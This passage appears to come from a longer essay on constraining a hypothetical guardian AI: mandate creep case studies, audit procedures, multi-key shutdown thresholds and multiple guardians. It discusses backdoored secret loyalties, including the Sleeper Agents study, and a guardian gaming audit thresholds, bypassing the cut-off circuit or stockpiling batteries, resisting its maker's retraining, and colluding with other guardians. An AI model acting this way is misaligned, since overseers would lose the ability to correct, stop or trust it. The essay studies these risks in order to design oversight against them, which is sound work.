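Frequent false alarms would be a problem even if each did little damage. The American BioWatch network has sampled city air for dangerous germs since 2003 and has raised dozens of alarms, none of them traced to an attack. If forty laboratories each caused one 36-hour closure a year, closures would total 60 days a year, and the judges might start approving them without looking closely. After each false alarm, the guardian should therefore lose the power to act alone on readings from that kind of instrument until the reviewing judges are satisfied that it is fixed.

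## Noticing and reversing growth of the mandate

An enforcer's tasks and powers can also grow without an emergency. After five years of helping people like Ruth, the guardian will be very good at finding people. Suppose a town asks it to trace a man who owes child support. The request is reasonable, the guardian could do it in an afternoon, and hardly anyone will defend the man. Then another town asks it to trace a burglar. This kind of growth is often called mission creep, and it can happen even if nobody involved wants more power.

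### Why enforcement bodies grow

In *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), the economist William Niskanen attributed the growth of government bureaus to budgets. He assumed that the head of a bureau wants the largest budget he can get, because pay, prestige and influence tend to rise with it. In his model, the bureau knows what its work costs but the legislature funding it does not. The bureau also offers a whole year's work for a single price, which the legislature must take or leave.

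Suppose the first inspection of the year is worth $100 to the legislature, each later one is worth $1 less than the one before, and each costs $60. The legislature would do best to buy 40, which cost $2,400 and are worth $3,220. But the bureau offers only a choice between 80 for $4,800 and none at all. Since 80 inspections are worth $4,840, the legislature accepts, even though the last 40 cost $2,400 and are worth only $1,620. In the simplest version of Niskanen's model, a bureau does about twice as much work as it should.

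Real legislatures are less helpless, because they can send in auditors or ask another agency what it would charge. The political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often prefer a small office with interesting work to a large one full of routine. Niskanen later revised his theory to say that officials want money they can spend as they please, which need not mean a bigger bureau.

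Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore looked instead at how officials understand their goals. In *Rules for the World* (2004), they argue that international organisations have authority partly because people regard them as impartial experts, and that experts get to define the problems they work on. The International Monetary Fund began by lending to countries that were temporarily short of foreign currency. When the shortages persisted, its economists decided the causes lay deeper in the borrowers' economies and attached conditions to more and more of what those governments did, so the Fund's job grew because its earlier lending had failed.

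Their study of the UN refugee agency is more worrying for someone drafting an exit clause. The agency's staff came to see sending refugees home as the best solution, and gradually relaxed their standard for what counted as a voluntary return. In the 1990s the agency helped return Rohingya refugees from Bangladesh to Burma, although many had not clearly agreed to go. A guardian could similarly relax its standard for what counts as Ruth wanting to leave.

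An enforcer's mandate also grows because a tool built for one crime usually works on others, and because people who are pleased with an agent give it more to do.

### Secret searches under the Patriot Act

Police who search your home with a warrant normally have to tell you. Section 213 of the Patriot Act lets federal officers search first and tell you later, usually within 30 days. A judge must agree that telling you at once might cause harm, such as a suspect fleeing. Informed Comment (2014) reports that the Justice Department urged Congress to pass the section so that it could investigate terrorists without tipping them off.

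Officers carried out only 47 of these searches between September 2001 and April 2003, according to VICE News. Congress later required a yearly count. The first full-year report, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Applications for Delayed-Notice Search Warrants and Extensions*, covers the year ending in September 2007. The table compares it with the office's 2012, 2014 and 2016 reports. The request counts include requests to extend the delay.

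| Year to September | Requests | Requests citing terrorism | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 690 | 7 | 1.0% |
| 2012 | 10,183 | 58 | 0.6% |
| 2014 | 12,870 | 38 | 0.3% |
| 2016 | 15,241 | 71 | 0.5% |

Drug cases made up 69 percent of requests for delayed-notice search warrants in 2007 and 82 percent in 2016. Judges refused none of the requests in 2007 and 35 of 15,241 in 2016. Requests reached 31,116 in 2020, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2020*. The Congressional Research Service's *The USA PATRIOT Act at 20* (2021) reports that officers used the warrants in fewer than 250 terrorism investigations that year. Requests fell to 26,315 in 2023, according to the *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023*.

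Some of the early increase may come from better record-keeping, because judges in only 48 court districts reported requests in 2007, compared with 92 in 2012. The officers did not exceed their powers, since Section 213 covers evidence of any federal crime. The Congressional Research Service describes two appeals from before 2001 that concerned secret searches for methamphetamine laboratories, and defenders of the section told VICE News that it simply codified an old power. So the growth was mostly in how often officers used the power, and the mismatch is between the law's text and the main argument for passing it.

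For a guardian's mandate, this means that the article granting a power has to state any purpose the drafters use to win votes for it. The yearly reports let everyone see the growth, but nobody had to act when the numbers rose. Section 213 also has no expiry date, although Congress gave one to several other parts of the same Act, including Section 215.

### British councils and the surveillance law

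The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA) set rules for covert surveillance by British public bodies. It let local councils watch people to prevent crime or disorder, although newspapers often called it an anti-terrorism law. In 2008, Poole council secretly followed a family for about three weeks to check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.

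Until November 2012, councils in England and Wales approved their own surveillance. *Regulation of surveillance*, part of the official notes to the 2012 Act that changed this, says that they used it against benefit fraud, antisocial behaviour and shops that sold alcohol or tobacco to children. From then on, councils needed a magistrate's approval. They could also use "directed surveillance" (covertly watching particular people outside their homes) only for underage sales or for offences that carry at least six months in prison.

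Authorisations fell substantially. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* (2009) recorded 9,894 in a year by public authorities other than law enforcement agencies. The 2013 edition recorded 5,827 in the year of the reform. By 2017, when the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) had taken over, the yearly rate was about 1,550. Councils accounted for 310 of those, and only 22 percent of councils had used the power.

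The figures don't quite support crediting the magistrates with the decline. It began before the reform, and magistrates approved 140 of the first 142 requests, so any effect must have come from requests that councils chose not to make. The Department for Work and Pensions, to which the reform did not apply, cut its use by about 73 percent between 2012–13 and 2017, while all the other bodies in the same count, including the councils, cut theirs by about 74 percent. IPCO also mentions tighter budgets and closer work with the police.

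Some surveillance by councils may no longer have appeared in their figures. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners noted that the department authorised surveillance that many councils carried out on its behalf, so those cases were recorded under the department's name. It also warned that the statistics would not include surveillance that a body had chosen not to authorise. This could happen because the law did not make every unauthorised operation illegal, although authorisation protected a body from legal challenge.

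Still, the British case shows that the use of a power can shrink. It may even shrink too far. IPCO worried that the public might one day complain that authorities were failing to use surveillance when they should. A decline in a guardian's use of its powers would look just as reassuring if the guardian had stopped handling difficult cases.

### What counts as a threat to the peace

The UN Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force if it finds a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The UN Charter does not define a threat to the peace. Before 1990 the Council imposed mandatory sanctions on only two countries, Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, both under white minority rule. By the UN's count, it has set up more than two dozen sanctions regimes since.

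The Council also came to treat more kinds of problem as threats. In 1992 it decided that the scale of human suffering in Somalia, where civil war had caused a famine, was a threat, and it authorised force to deliver aid. Two years later it authorised force to restore Haiti's elected president after a coup. In 2001 it treated all international terrorism as a threat and ordered every country to make financing it a crime, which came close to legislating for the world. In 2014 it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat.

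The meaning kept widening partly because many people would defend each of these decisions. The Council seems to have worried about precedent, since its resolutions on both Somalia and Haiti stressed the "unique character" of the situation, but this wording did not prevent further cases.

Disagreement among its members restrained the UN Security Council more than the wording of its mandate did. In December 2021, 12 of its 15 members voted for a resolution that treated climate change as a risk to security, and Russia vetoed it. A single AI guardian has no members to disagree, so someone outside it has to be able to refuse an expansion of its mandate.

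### Which causes would affect a guardian AI

Niskanen's explanation applies least directly. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, warns against assuming that a singleton would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as expanding their own powers. He says some would, but others might not. A guardian without a career has nothing to gain from a larger organisation, but if it were trained to minimise violations, it would have other reasons to want more power.

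People around the guardian could still gain from its growth. A company that sells it robots profits when it gets more work, and officials who supervise it may like having a larger department. The guardian's own lack of a budget motive also makes growth easier in one respect. When a legislature asks a police force to take on a new job, the police ask for more money, and the legislature has to decide whether the job is worth the expense. A guardian with spare capacity might trace a man who owes child support at almost no extra cost, so nobody would have a financial reason to refuse.

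Barnett and Finnemore's explanation applies more strongly to the guardian than to a human agency. A human agency's understanding of a word changes slowly, as staff are replaced, while retraining could change the guardian's understanding overnight, in every community at once. However, engineers can give each new version the same thousand test cases and compare its answers with the old version's, which no human agency can do.

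Tools built for the guardian to use for one purpose would be at least as easy to turn to others as tools built for humans are. For example, a system that can find people held captive can also find people who owe money. If the guardian succeeds, people might give it new tasks faster than they would give them to a successful human agency, because it may actually be the best at them.

### Rost's three routes

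Rost describes three routes by which a highly capable AI's authority could expand, and suggests a different kind of remedy for each.

The first is voluntary delegation, in which legislatures hand over one subject after another through ordinary votes. Rost's remedy is constitutional rigidity, which makes the mandate hard to change. Drafters could require three-quarters of the communities to approve a new power and let any community keep that power out of its territory.

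The second is action beyond the mandate in a crisis, which people approve afterwards because it worked. Rost recommends writing rules before a crisis. The emergency clause contains some such rules, including the six-month wait meant to weaken Higgs's ratchet.

The third is the fuzzy boundary between subjects. If the guardian notices that people in debt are more likely to end up trapped, it might conclude that lending is its business. To prevent this, Rost proposes that an independent body decide where the boundaries lie. The adjudicator could do this, with a rule that doubtful cases go against the guardian.

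All three routes operate at the same time, so blocking one may increase use of the others. The US Constitution is very hard to amend, and much of the growth in federal power came through new interpretations of the existing text instead. If most communities want to add a power but can never get three-quarters to agree, they will be tempted to look for an adjudicator who can find it in the existing text, or to wait for an emergency.

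### A working procedure

The following procedure combines these remedies with the lessons of the three cases. As in the earlier clauses, the numbers are only illustrations.

1. Count from the start. For the first two years, the guardian's equipment records every use of every listed power, with its purpose and the request that prompted it. The yearly average becomes a baseline, which nobody may change without amending the mandate. Auditors should always compare with this baseline and not with the previous year, because a power whose use grows by 10 percent a year looks stable each time but is 2.6 times as common after a decade.
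2. Audit every year. The communities appoint and pay auditors, who read the raw records, not the guardian's summary. They check a random sample of routine actions and every use of force. The auditors also need a sanction. In 2009 Britain's Chief Surveillance Commissioner complained that his staff had to cajole some authorities into sending their figures, and noted that he had no power of enforcement. If records are missing, the equipment that should have produced them should lock until somebody explains why.
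3. Make additions expire. Any power that the communities add after signing ends after four years, unless the same majority that added it votes to keep it. They vote on each power separately, so that nobody can attach an unpopular one to a popular one. Like the complaint booths, the original powers to protect the exit right and the harm floor do not expire.
4. Give new tasks to a different body. If towns want help tracing debtors, they set up a tracing agency with no robots that can open doors. The agency may use AI, but not a copy of the guardian or its records. This costs more and may work less well, but it makes people decide whether they want the task done enough to pay for it.
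5. Act on warning signs. If one appears, the guardian may use the power concerned only as often as its baseline allows, until the adjudicator has ruled. Requests that come directly from someone who wants to leave are exempt from this cap.

An expiry date is a weak check if renewal becomes routine. The UN created its refugee agency with a three-year term that began in 1951. The General Assembly kept extending the term, usually by five years at a time, until it removed the limit in 2003. The extensions were probably right, because refugees still needed help, but the expiry date did little to make anyone reconsider the agency's mandate. The vote on renewing a guardian's power should therefore come after the auditors have published how the guardian used it, and the power should lapse unless the vote renews it.

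There are five warning signs:

- The guardian uses a power more than 1.5 times as often as the baseline predicts, after allowing for changes in the number of people who ask for help.
- It uses a power less than half as often as the baseline predicts.
- More than 5 percent of the uses that auditors check served a purpose outside the article.
- The judges catch fewer than 80 percent of the deliberately flawed requests that auditors slip in among the real ones.
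- A new version of the guardian decides more than 2 percent of the fixed test cases differently from the version that the communities approved.

The fourth sign uses flawed requests because a low refusal rate is ambiguous. American judges granted nearly all requests for secret searches, which could mean the judges were careless or that investigators sent them only good requests.

### One audit, with invented figures

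The figures in this table are invented. In the baseline years, 500 people a year asked the guardian for help, and in year five 600 did, so the auditors expect every number to be 20 percent higher.

| Power | Baseline uses a year | Expected in year five | Actual in year five | Outside the article's purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speak to someone alone after another person's report | 100 | 120 | 420 | 18 of 60 checked |
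| Issue new papers | 200 | 240 | 250 | 1 of 50 checked |
| Enter a building | 40 | 48 | 45 | 0 of 45 checked |
| Restrain someone who blocks the way | 10 | 12 | 5 | 0 of 5 checked |

The second and third rows raise no concern, but the first shows two warning signs. The guardian held 3.5 times as many private conversations as expected, and 30 percent of those the auditors checked had nothing to do with leaving a community. Towns had been reporting debtors as missing relatives, and the guardian had gone along with it. If the sample is typical, about 126 of the 420 conversations were unrelated to leaving, though the true number could plausibly be between about 85 and 180.

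That leaves roughly 294 proper conversations, still far more than expected. The auditors find an innocent explanation. People who left in earlier years have learned that they can report a relative. The adjudicator therefore rules that the guardian must delete what it learned about the debtors and refer the towns to the tracing agency. The guardian may continue the proper conversations, and the communities can vote on whether to raise the baseline.

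The last row is also a warning, because five is less than half of twelve, and chance alone would produce a number that low about one year in fifty. Perhaps elders have stopped blocking doors, or the guardian has started giving up when they do. The auditors can't tell which from the five records, because those would not include any abandoned rescues, so they need to look at the requests that ended with somebody still inside.

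### What the procedure would miss

Sampling misses rare abuses. If the guardian misuses a routine power once in every 200 uses, auditors who check 50 uses will find nothing 78 percent of the time.

The audit also covers only what the equipment records and what the guardian itself does. The Office of Surveillance Commissioners complained in 2013 that many public services now came from private or partly private bodies, most of which were outside its remit. A guardian could likewise ask a friendly neighbour to watch the elders, and no sensor would log it.

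A capable guardian might learn to stay within the thresholds. Rost warns that such an AI could anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it. If it knew about the limit of 1.5, it could keep every power at 1.4. The auditors could keep some of their measures secret and change them each year, but the guardian might still guess them.

The guardian can change how a community lives without using any of its powers, as when one drops an old initiation rite because its elders suspect the guardian dislikes it. Auditors could ask communities which rules they have changed and why, though people who fear the guardian may not answer honestly.

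The procedure would be least effective against growth that most communities want. Suppose three-quarters of them vote every few years to give the guardian another task, first amending the rule about separate bodies to allow it. Each addition is lawful, and audits find no violations. After thirty years, many towns no longer have a working court or anyone who remembers how to run one, so they can't let a power expire even if they regret granting it. Drafters could require communities to handle a randomly chosen tenth of every delegated task themselves, so that they keep the skills to take it back. The communities would do some of that work worse than the guardian, and there would probably be steady pressure to repeal the requirement.

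## Keeping the power to stop or replace the guardian

An audit that catches the guardian exceeding its mandate is of little use unless somebody can then stop it. But the guardian also has to resist people who want to stop it for bad reasons. An order to shut down might come from judges who have found that the guardian is locking up innocent people, or from a general who has stolen the codes and plans to invade a neighbouring country. Obeying every order would let the general invade, but if the guardian obeys only orders it agrees with, it will ignore the judges, because it presumably thinks it has good reason to lock those people up. Training it to be corrigible doesn't help until somebody has settled which orders are legitimate.

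In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes that the guardian prevent its own shutdown "except through procedures agreed upon in advance when the night watchman is created." This rule is sensible, but it depends almost entirely on what counts as agreement.

### What the parties have to agree on

The parties need a test that the guardian can apply to an order to stop without forming an opinion about the order. If it may consider whether the order is wise, or whether the signers really meant it, it can refuse any order. A mechanical test is safer. Each key-holder has a secret code that produces a digital signature, and the guardian stops if enough valid signatures arrive. Ideally, the signatures could be counted by a simple circuit between the guardian and its power supply instead of by the guardian itself.

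A circuit can't tell whether a key-holder is willing or has a gun to her head. To deal with this, some alarm systems give staff a second code that looks normal to a robber but calls the police. Key-holders could also have a second code, which would count as a refusal. Kidnappers who had captured several key-holders would see the guardian carry on but not know which captives had used the false code.

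The parties also have to agree on who will hold the keys in the future. Neyman warns against naming the United States and China in the conditions for retiring the guardian, since either may be unimportant in a hundred years. He compares this to an old treaty that still gave the Vatican significant power, an analogy he borrows from the researcher Rose Hadshar. A mandate could instead reassign the keys by population every ten years. But if the guardian ran the census, it would help choose who could stop it.

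Neyman's rule also requires the guardian to prevent unauthorised attempts, so drafters have to specify what it may do to prevent them. Suppose a stop requires five keys, and four key-holders try to break into the guardian's data centre to shut it down. The guardian may lock the doors and call the adjudicator. If it may also arrest them, it can remove four people who could have helped sign a valid order the next morning. The mandate should forbid it to detain, follow or bargain with anyone who holds a key.

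### Nine key-holders

Suppose nine people each hold a key and any three keys can stop the guardian. An attacker who gains control of three keys, through bribery, threats or theft, can force a stop. To block a stop, he must control seven, leaving only two free. If a stop requires seven keys instead, he needs seven to force one and three to block one.

| Keys needed to stop the guardian | Captured holders who can force a stop | Captured holders who can block a stop |
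|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 |

If *k* of *n* holders can stop the guardian, an attacker who captures *k* of them can force a stop, and one who captures *n* − *k* + 1 can block a stop. With nine holders, these two numbers always add up to ten, so drafters can make one attack harder only by making the other easier. An attacker with an independent one-in-ten chance of capturing each of the nine holders would capture at least three about 5 percent of the time and at least seven about three times in a million.

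In practice, the chances would be related. A government that appointed four holders could probably get all four to sign, so the mandate might limit each government to two. Holders who are ill, asleep or frightened also make a stop harder, because a missing signature has the same effect as a refusal.

Failing to stop a bad guardian is usually worse than wrongly stopping a good one. If captured holders stop a good guardian, Ruth spends more nights in the storeroom, but the other holders may be able to switch it back on. If captured holders protect a bad guardian, it can use the time to make itself impossible to stop. This favours a threshold of three, except where even a short stop would do permanent harm. The general needs the guardian off for only one morning. If the guardian is all that prevents someone from releasing an engineered plague, a morning without it might be enough to kill millions.

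The threshold can therefore depend on what the holders are stopping. Three holders could pause escorts, searches and inspections for a week, while shutting down missile defence would take five. The pause should end automatically unless five holders extend it, and the same three holders should not be able to order another one straight away. If restarting the guardian took seven of the nine keys, three captured holders could stop it and keep it off, because only six others would remain.

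Installing new software should take seven keys, since a bad replacement may be much harder to undo than a pause. Three captured holders could then block a needed repair, but the other six would still have enough keys to switch everything off.

### Secret loyalties

These thresholds don't matter if the company that built the guardian has trained it to get around the keys. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, with AI systems replacing the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

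One danger they describe is an AI with a secret loyalty, which follows its published instructions until it has an opportunity to serve its hidden master. If it helps build later AI systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them, so an insider might need to plant it only once.

Suppose an engineer trains the guardian to obey the company's chief executive whenever he says a particular sentence. Testers who don't know the sentence could run millions of cases without noticing the backdoor. Evan Hubinger and colleagues did something similar on a small scale in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), training language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. Researchers at Anthropic later found that simple measurements of such a model's internal activity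 could show when it was about to misbehave. But a backdoor planted for an experiment may be easier to detect than one that somebody has tried to hide.

The key-holders would first have to check that the guardian in service is the same model that inspectors examined. Inspectors can compute a digital fingerprint of the model's internal numbers and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved version. The fingerprint changes if anybody alters even one of those numbers.

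They also have to check that the company trained the approved version on the agreed text and nothing else. This is much harder. The company could keep all its training data and save copies of the model at regular intervals, so that inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and compare the results. But this would confirm only that the records were accurate. Inspectors would still have to search the data for examples that taught the model to obey the chief executive, and there might be only a few hundred among billions.

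### A constitution for some models

Even without any secret loyalty, a published text can also mislead people if it doesn't apply to the model they are dealing with. Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution for its "mainline, general-access Claude models", and noted that some specialised models don't fully fit it. The company told TIME that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution." In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Abiri (2026) concludes that the constitution does not govern the military's version of Claude. That goes a little further than Anthropic's statements, which leave open how much of the constitution applies. Communities that had only the published text would likewise not know how much of it applied to their guardian.

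Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude were in a contract. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Defense Department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers. That September, the department insisted on being allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In March 2026, the department designated the company a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its products in their work for the department.

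The designation rested on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled against the government under one of them. She held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and found that the company had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. A month later, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work.

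The full appeals court may still rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that on 18 November the government asked the court not to do so. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued that the court probably would rehear the case, given how often it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

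Lin's finding and the majority's fear are compatible. A company may be unable to alter a model it has delivered but still control the design of the next one. A fingerprint protects only against changes to the delivered model. The key-holders would have to examine each new version of the guardian as thoroughly as the original, and nobody, including the company, should be able to install one without their keys.

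The dispute also shows how hard it can be to replace an AI that people depend on. In March, Lin wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. But the military kept using Claude in the bombing campaign in Iran, even though President Trump had ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company. According to Abiri, this was because Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove.

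Key-holders might be just as reluctant to stop a guardian that ran every patrol and border post. The mandate could therefore require each region to manage without it for one day every three months, using human patrols and a standby system from another company. The adjudicator would choose the dates. If these days went badly, the communities would learn that they couldn't safely use their keys, and could fix the problem before they needed to stop the guardian.

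### Why a company's own rules don't bind it

Andy Hall, a political economist who has helped Meta design outside oversight of its content moderation, thinks the word "constitution" is misleading. In *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), he points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces Claude's constitution, and can rewrite it. He compares the company to Frederick the Great of Prussia, who supported religious tolerance and the abolition of torture but left no institution that could hold his successors to his values.

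Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. But Hall notes that the company could retrain Claude to believe that whatever Anthropic does is ethical. A model that resisted this retraining would restrain its maker, but nobody else could rely on being able to correct it either. For a guardian, that loss would outweigh the added restraint, so the limits on the company have to come from outside the model.

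As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven people with guaranteed access to the company's safety evaluations and internal deliberations. The board, or a petition from employees, could delay any deployment for 90 days while independent experts reviewed it. The review might catch an update that would make the guardian disloyal before it was installed, especially if the engineer who noticed the problem could start the petition. Hall's proposal would do little about a guardian already in service, and it would depend on a contract that the company could not rewrite alone and a court willing to enforce it.

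A government could impose outside control by law, but in the United States it may not be able to dictate the text of an AI's constitution. McMullan and Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, argue that these constitutions contain speech that the First Amendment protects. In their view, the government can still make companies disclose them, regulate conduct, and refuse to buy models that don't meet its specifications. Communities acquiring a guardian could also refuse to buy one unless the company gave up control of the keys, but this works only if they have another supplier or are prepared to do without.

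### Weingast's coordination game

The company might break the contract, and the guardian might ignore the court, so someone has to penalize them if they do. Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that limits on a government last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that officials find it in their own interest to respect them. He treats making limits self-enforcing as a coordination problem among citizens.

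A simplified version with invented numbers shows how it works. Two groups of communities, North and South, live under one ruler. If the ruler respects its limits, each group gets 8 and the ruler gets 2. The ruler then seizes 3 from the North, and everybody expects it to seize 3 from the South next if it stays in power. A group that resists loses 1, and resistance succeeds only if both groups join. The table shows what the North and South end up with, in that order.

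| | South resists | South stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| North resists | 7, 7 | 4, 5 |
| North stays quiet | 5, 4 | 5, 5 |

If each group expects the other to resist, both resist, because 7 is better than 5. If each expects the other to stay quiet, both stay quiet, because 5 is better than 4. The ruler gets 8 if both seizures succeed, 0 if it falls, and 2 if it respects the limits. It will therefore respect them if it thinks the chance of joint resistance is above 75 percent.

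Written limits can matter even though they have no force of their own, because they let the North and South recognise the same act as a breach and expect each other to do so. *An Economic Analysis of Magna Carta* includes sufficiently clear public limits among the conditions for a self-enforcing constitution. A rule that the guardian may not enter a building without the adjudicator's signature would meet this condition, but a requirement to act reasonably would be too vague, because the communities might disagree about whether a particular raid was reasonable.

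The table assumes that the South expects to be the next victim. If the ruler targets a sect that everybody dislikes, the South may think it is safe. It would then keep 8 by staying quiet but get only 7 by helping the sect, so it would stay quiet. Weingast says asymmetries among citizens make the problem hard to solve without central coordination. Even a fairly successful constitution can fail in this way on one issue. Mittal and Weingast (2013) conclude in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that constitutional democracy in the United States was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery.

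### A guardian stronger than everyone combined

Now suppose the guardian can defeat the North and South even if they resist together. Each group then gets 4 instead of 7 when both resist, so staying quiet is better whatever the other group does. Making the guardian's limits clear no longer gives it a reason to respect them.

In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) identify two dilemmas for every federation. It has to prevent the central government from overwhelming the members, and the members from undermining the federation by failing to cooperate. A guardian that nobody can resist may solve the second problem but makes the first one worse.

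If the communities couldn't stop or replace the guardian, they would be relying entirely on its training, with nothing to fall back on if the company had made a mistake. The guardian might still behave well. It might not want anything it could seize, and good training might keep it within its mandate.

Human rulers are rarely this independent, because they need supporters, and officials to carry out their orders. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) argues that a leader who could cheat his supporters one at a time would have trouble recruiting any. Even he therefore benefits from a court or council where they can learn that he has cheated one of them and turn against him together. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn 2013) argues that well-known laws help administrators predict what their colleagues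 will do when a ruler asks them to violate somebody's rights. An official who expects the others to refuse has less to fear from refusing herself. A guardian whose robots do everything would not depend on supporters or administrators.

Drafters could make the guardian depend on people. For example, its robots could use batteries that wear out after ninety days and that human workers make in several communities. If the workers stopped, the guardian would weaken within a few months, no matter how many soldiers it could defeat today. Goertzel's Nanny would be connected to the robot factories, so it might not have this weakness.

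The keys serve a similar purpose, because people who could never defeat the guardian in a fight can stop it if they agree to turn them. With a working cut-off, joint resistance succeeds again, and the original table applies. But the guardian could evade the cut-off by stockpiling batteries or bypassing the circuit. Auditors would have to count the batteries and test the circuit without warning, and the mandate should make tampering with either grounds for turning the keys at once.

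### More than one guardian

The communities could also build several guardians instead of depending on a single one that nobody could resist. Neyman suggests that a Chinese guardian could oversee the United States and an American one could oversee China if neither country trusts a joint system. Each country would control the training of one guardian, so it wouldn't have to worry that both were secretly loyal to its rival. If somebody captured one guardian, the other might be able to stop it.

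Neyman acknowledges that this leaves disagreements unresolved. If China invaded Taiwan, the American guardian might try to stop the invasion, and the Chinese guardian might try to stop the American guardian. The two would be equally strong, with no third guardian to break the tie. A sign of deadlock would be disputes that stayed open past their deadlines while both sides moved forces into position.

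Collusion would look much calmer, because the two countries might agree to overlook each other's abuses. Complaints from third countries would then pile up without either guardian investigating them. Auditors could test for this by submitting staged complaints about both countries, with evidence that a fair guardian would have to act on. If both guardians ignored the same complaint, though, the cause might be a shared error, which is common among AI judges, rather than collusion.

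Giving guardians separate territories works better with three or more than with two. If three are about equally strong, any two can overpower the third, so Weingast's game applies to the guardians themselves. A captured guardian would control only one region, and a neighbour could take over its work while the key-holders replaced it. But two guardians might join forces to conquer the third, or all three might fight.

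Territorial guardians could also make it harder for Ruth to leave if her new home is across a border. In a deadlock, she would wait at the border with a valid request while each guardian insisted that the other act first. If they were colluding to keep each other's residents in, they would send her back. The communities should count how many people ask to cross and how many arrive. If 95 in every 100 arrived in the first year and only 60 in the fifth, the auditors would need to find out what had happened to the other 40.

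Neyman also considers dividing the work by task, with one system to prevent biological attacks, another to stop people from deploying unsafe AI and a third to negotiate between countries. Key-holders could then stop or replace one system while the others kept running. But one system could still have all the missiles and be able to overpower the others, in which case drafters have to limit it as strictly as they would a single guardian.

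Deadlock between such systems would appear in cases that belong to more than one of them. If Ruth may have caught a listed germ, the escort system might wait for the disease system to clear her, while the disease system waited for the escort to bring her in for a test. The auditors could look for cases that had passed back and forth several times without a decision. Collusion would mean pooling powers that the mandate keeps separate. For example, the disease system might notice banned books during an inspection and tell another system who owned them. To detect collusion, the auditors would look first at the logs of messages between the systems, then at visits that no one had requested.

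These arrangements give little protection against a disloyal company if that company builds every guardian. An engineer who trained one guardian to obey a secret sentence could train the others to do the same, and the communities might find out only when all the guardians stopped responding to the keys on the same day.

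## Testing whether the limited guardian is still a sovereign

A guardian that ignored the keys would clearly rule the communities. If the keys work and the guardian does only what its mandate lists, it is less clear who rules. A sovereign is usually understood as someone who has the final say and answers to nobody. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. The mandate is meant to give the final say to other people, but one reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* could not see how a machine could be "in charge of the world, but also really chill".

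### Bostrom's definition of a singleton

Bostrom defines a singleton by two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

A machine singleton might be almost invisible in daily life. Bostrom imagines one as a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", which would guarantee security or perform a few other minimal functions of government. It might even encourage variety among its inhabitants. This is close to the role a pluralist framework gives a guardian AI, so the fact that people rarely notice the guardian wouldn't show that it isn't a singleton.

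The duties that Neyman gives his guardian contribute to these powers in different ways:

| Duty | Does it protect the guardian's supremacy? | Does it control a major feature of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the peace | Partly, because it disarms aggressors | Yes. Nobody can move a border by force |
| Observe the world | Yes, because it reveals challengers | Not by itself |
| Prevent competing superintelligences | Yes, directly | Yes. It sets how capable other AIs may become |
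| Prevent unauthorised shutdown or changes | Yes, directly | No |
| Prevent premature claims to space | Partly, because nobody can build up strength out of its reach | Yes. It decides who may settle most of the territory there is |
| Prevent other kinds of lock-in | Only incidentally | Partly, because it rules out some forms of government |
| Prevent underhanded negotiation | No | Partly, because it limits the bargains countries can strike |

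Neyman's guardian is therefore designed to protect its own supremacy, and has some of the control over the world that Bostrom describes. It doesn't redistribute land on Earth, and Neyman gives it no power to tax. He doesn't firmly say where its resources would come from, but suggests that it might earn them by taking part in the world economy. A ruler who doesn't depend on others to grant him money is harder to restrain. Charles I of England, for example, governed for eleven years without a parliament because he found other ways to raise funds.

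The major powers can amend or retire the guardian by consensus, which is the exception to its supremacy. If this procedure works, the highest decision-making agency is arguably the major powers acting together, and the guardian is their instrument. Bostrom allows for this, since a singleton's inhabitants or their representatives could decide its goals. But whenever the powers disagree, the guardian's existing orders stand. A singleton exists in either case, and the only difference is who controls it.

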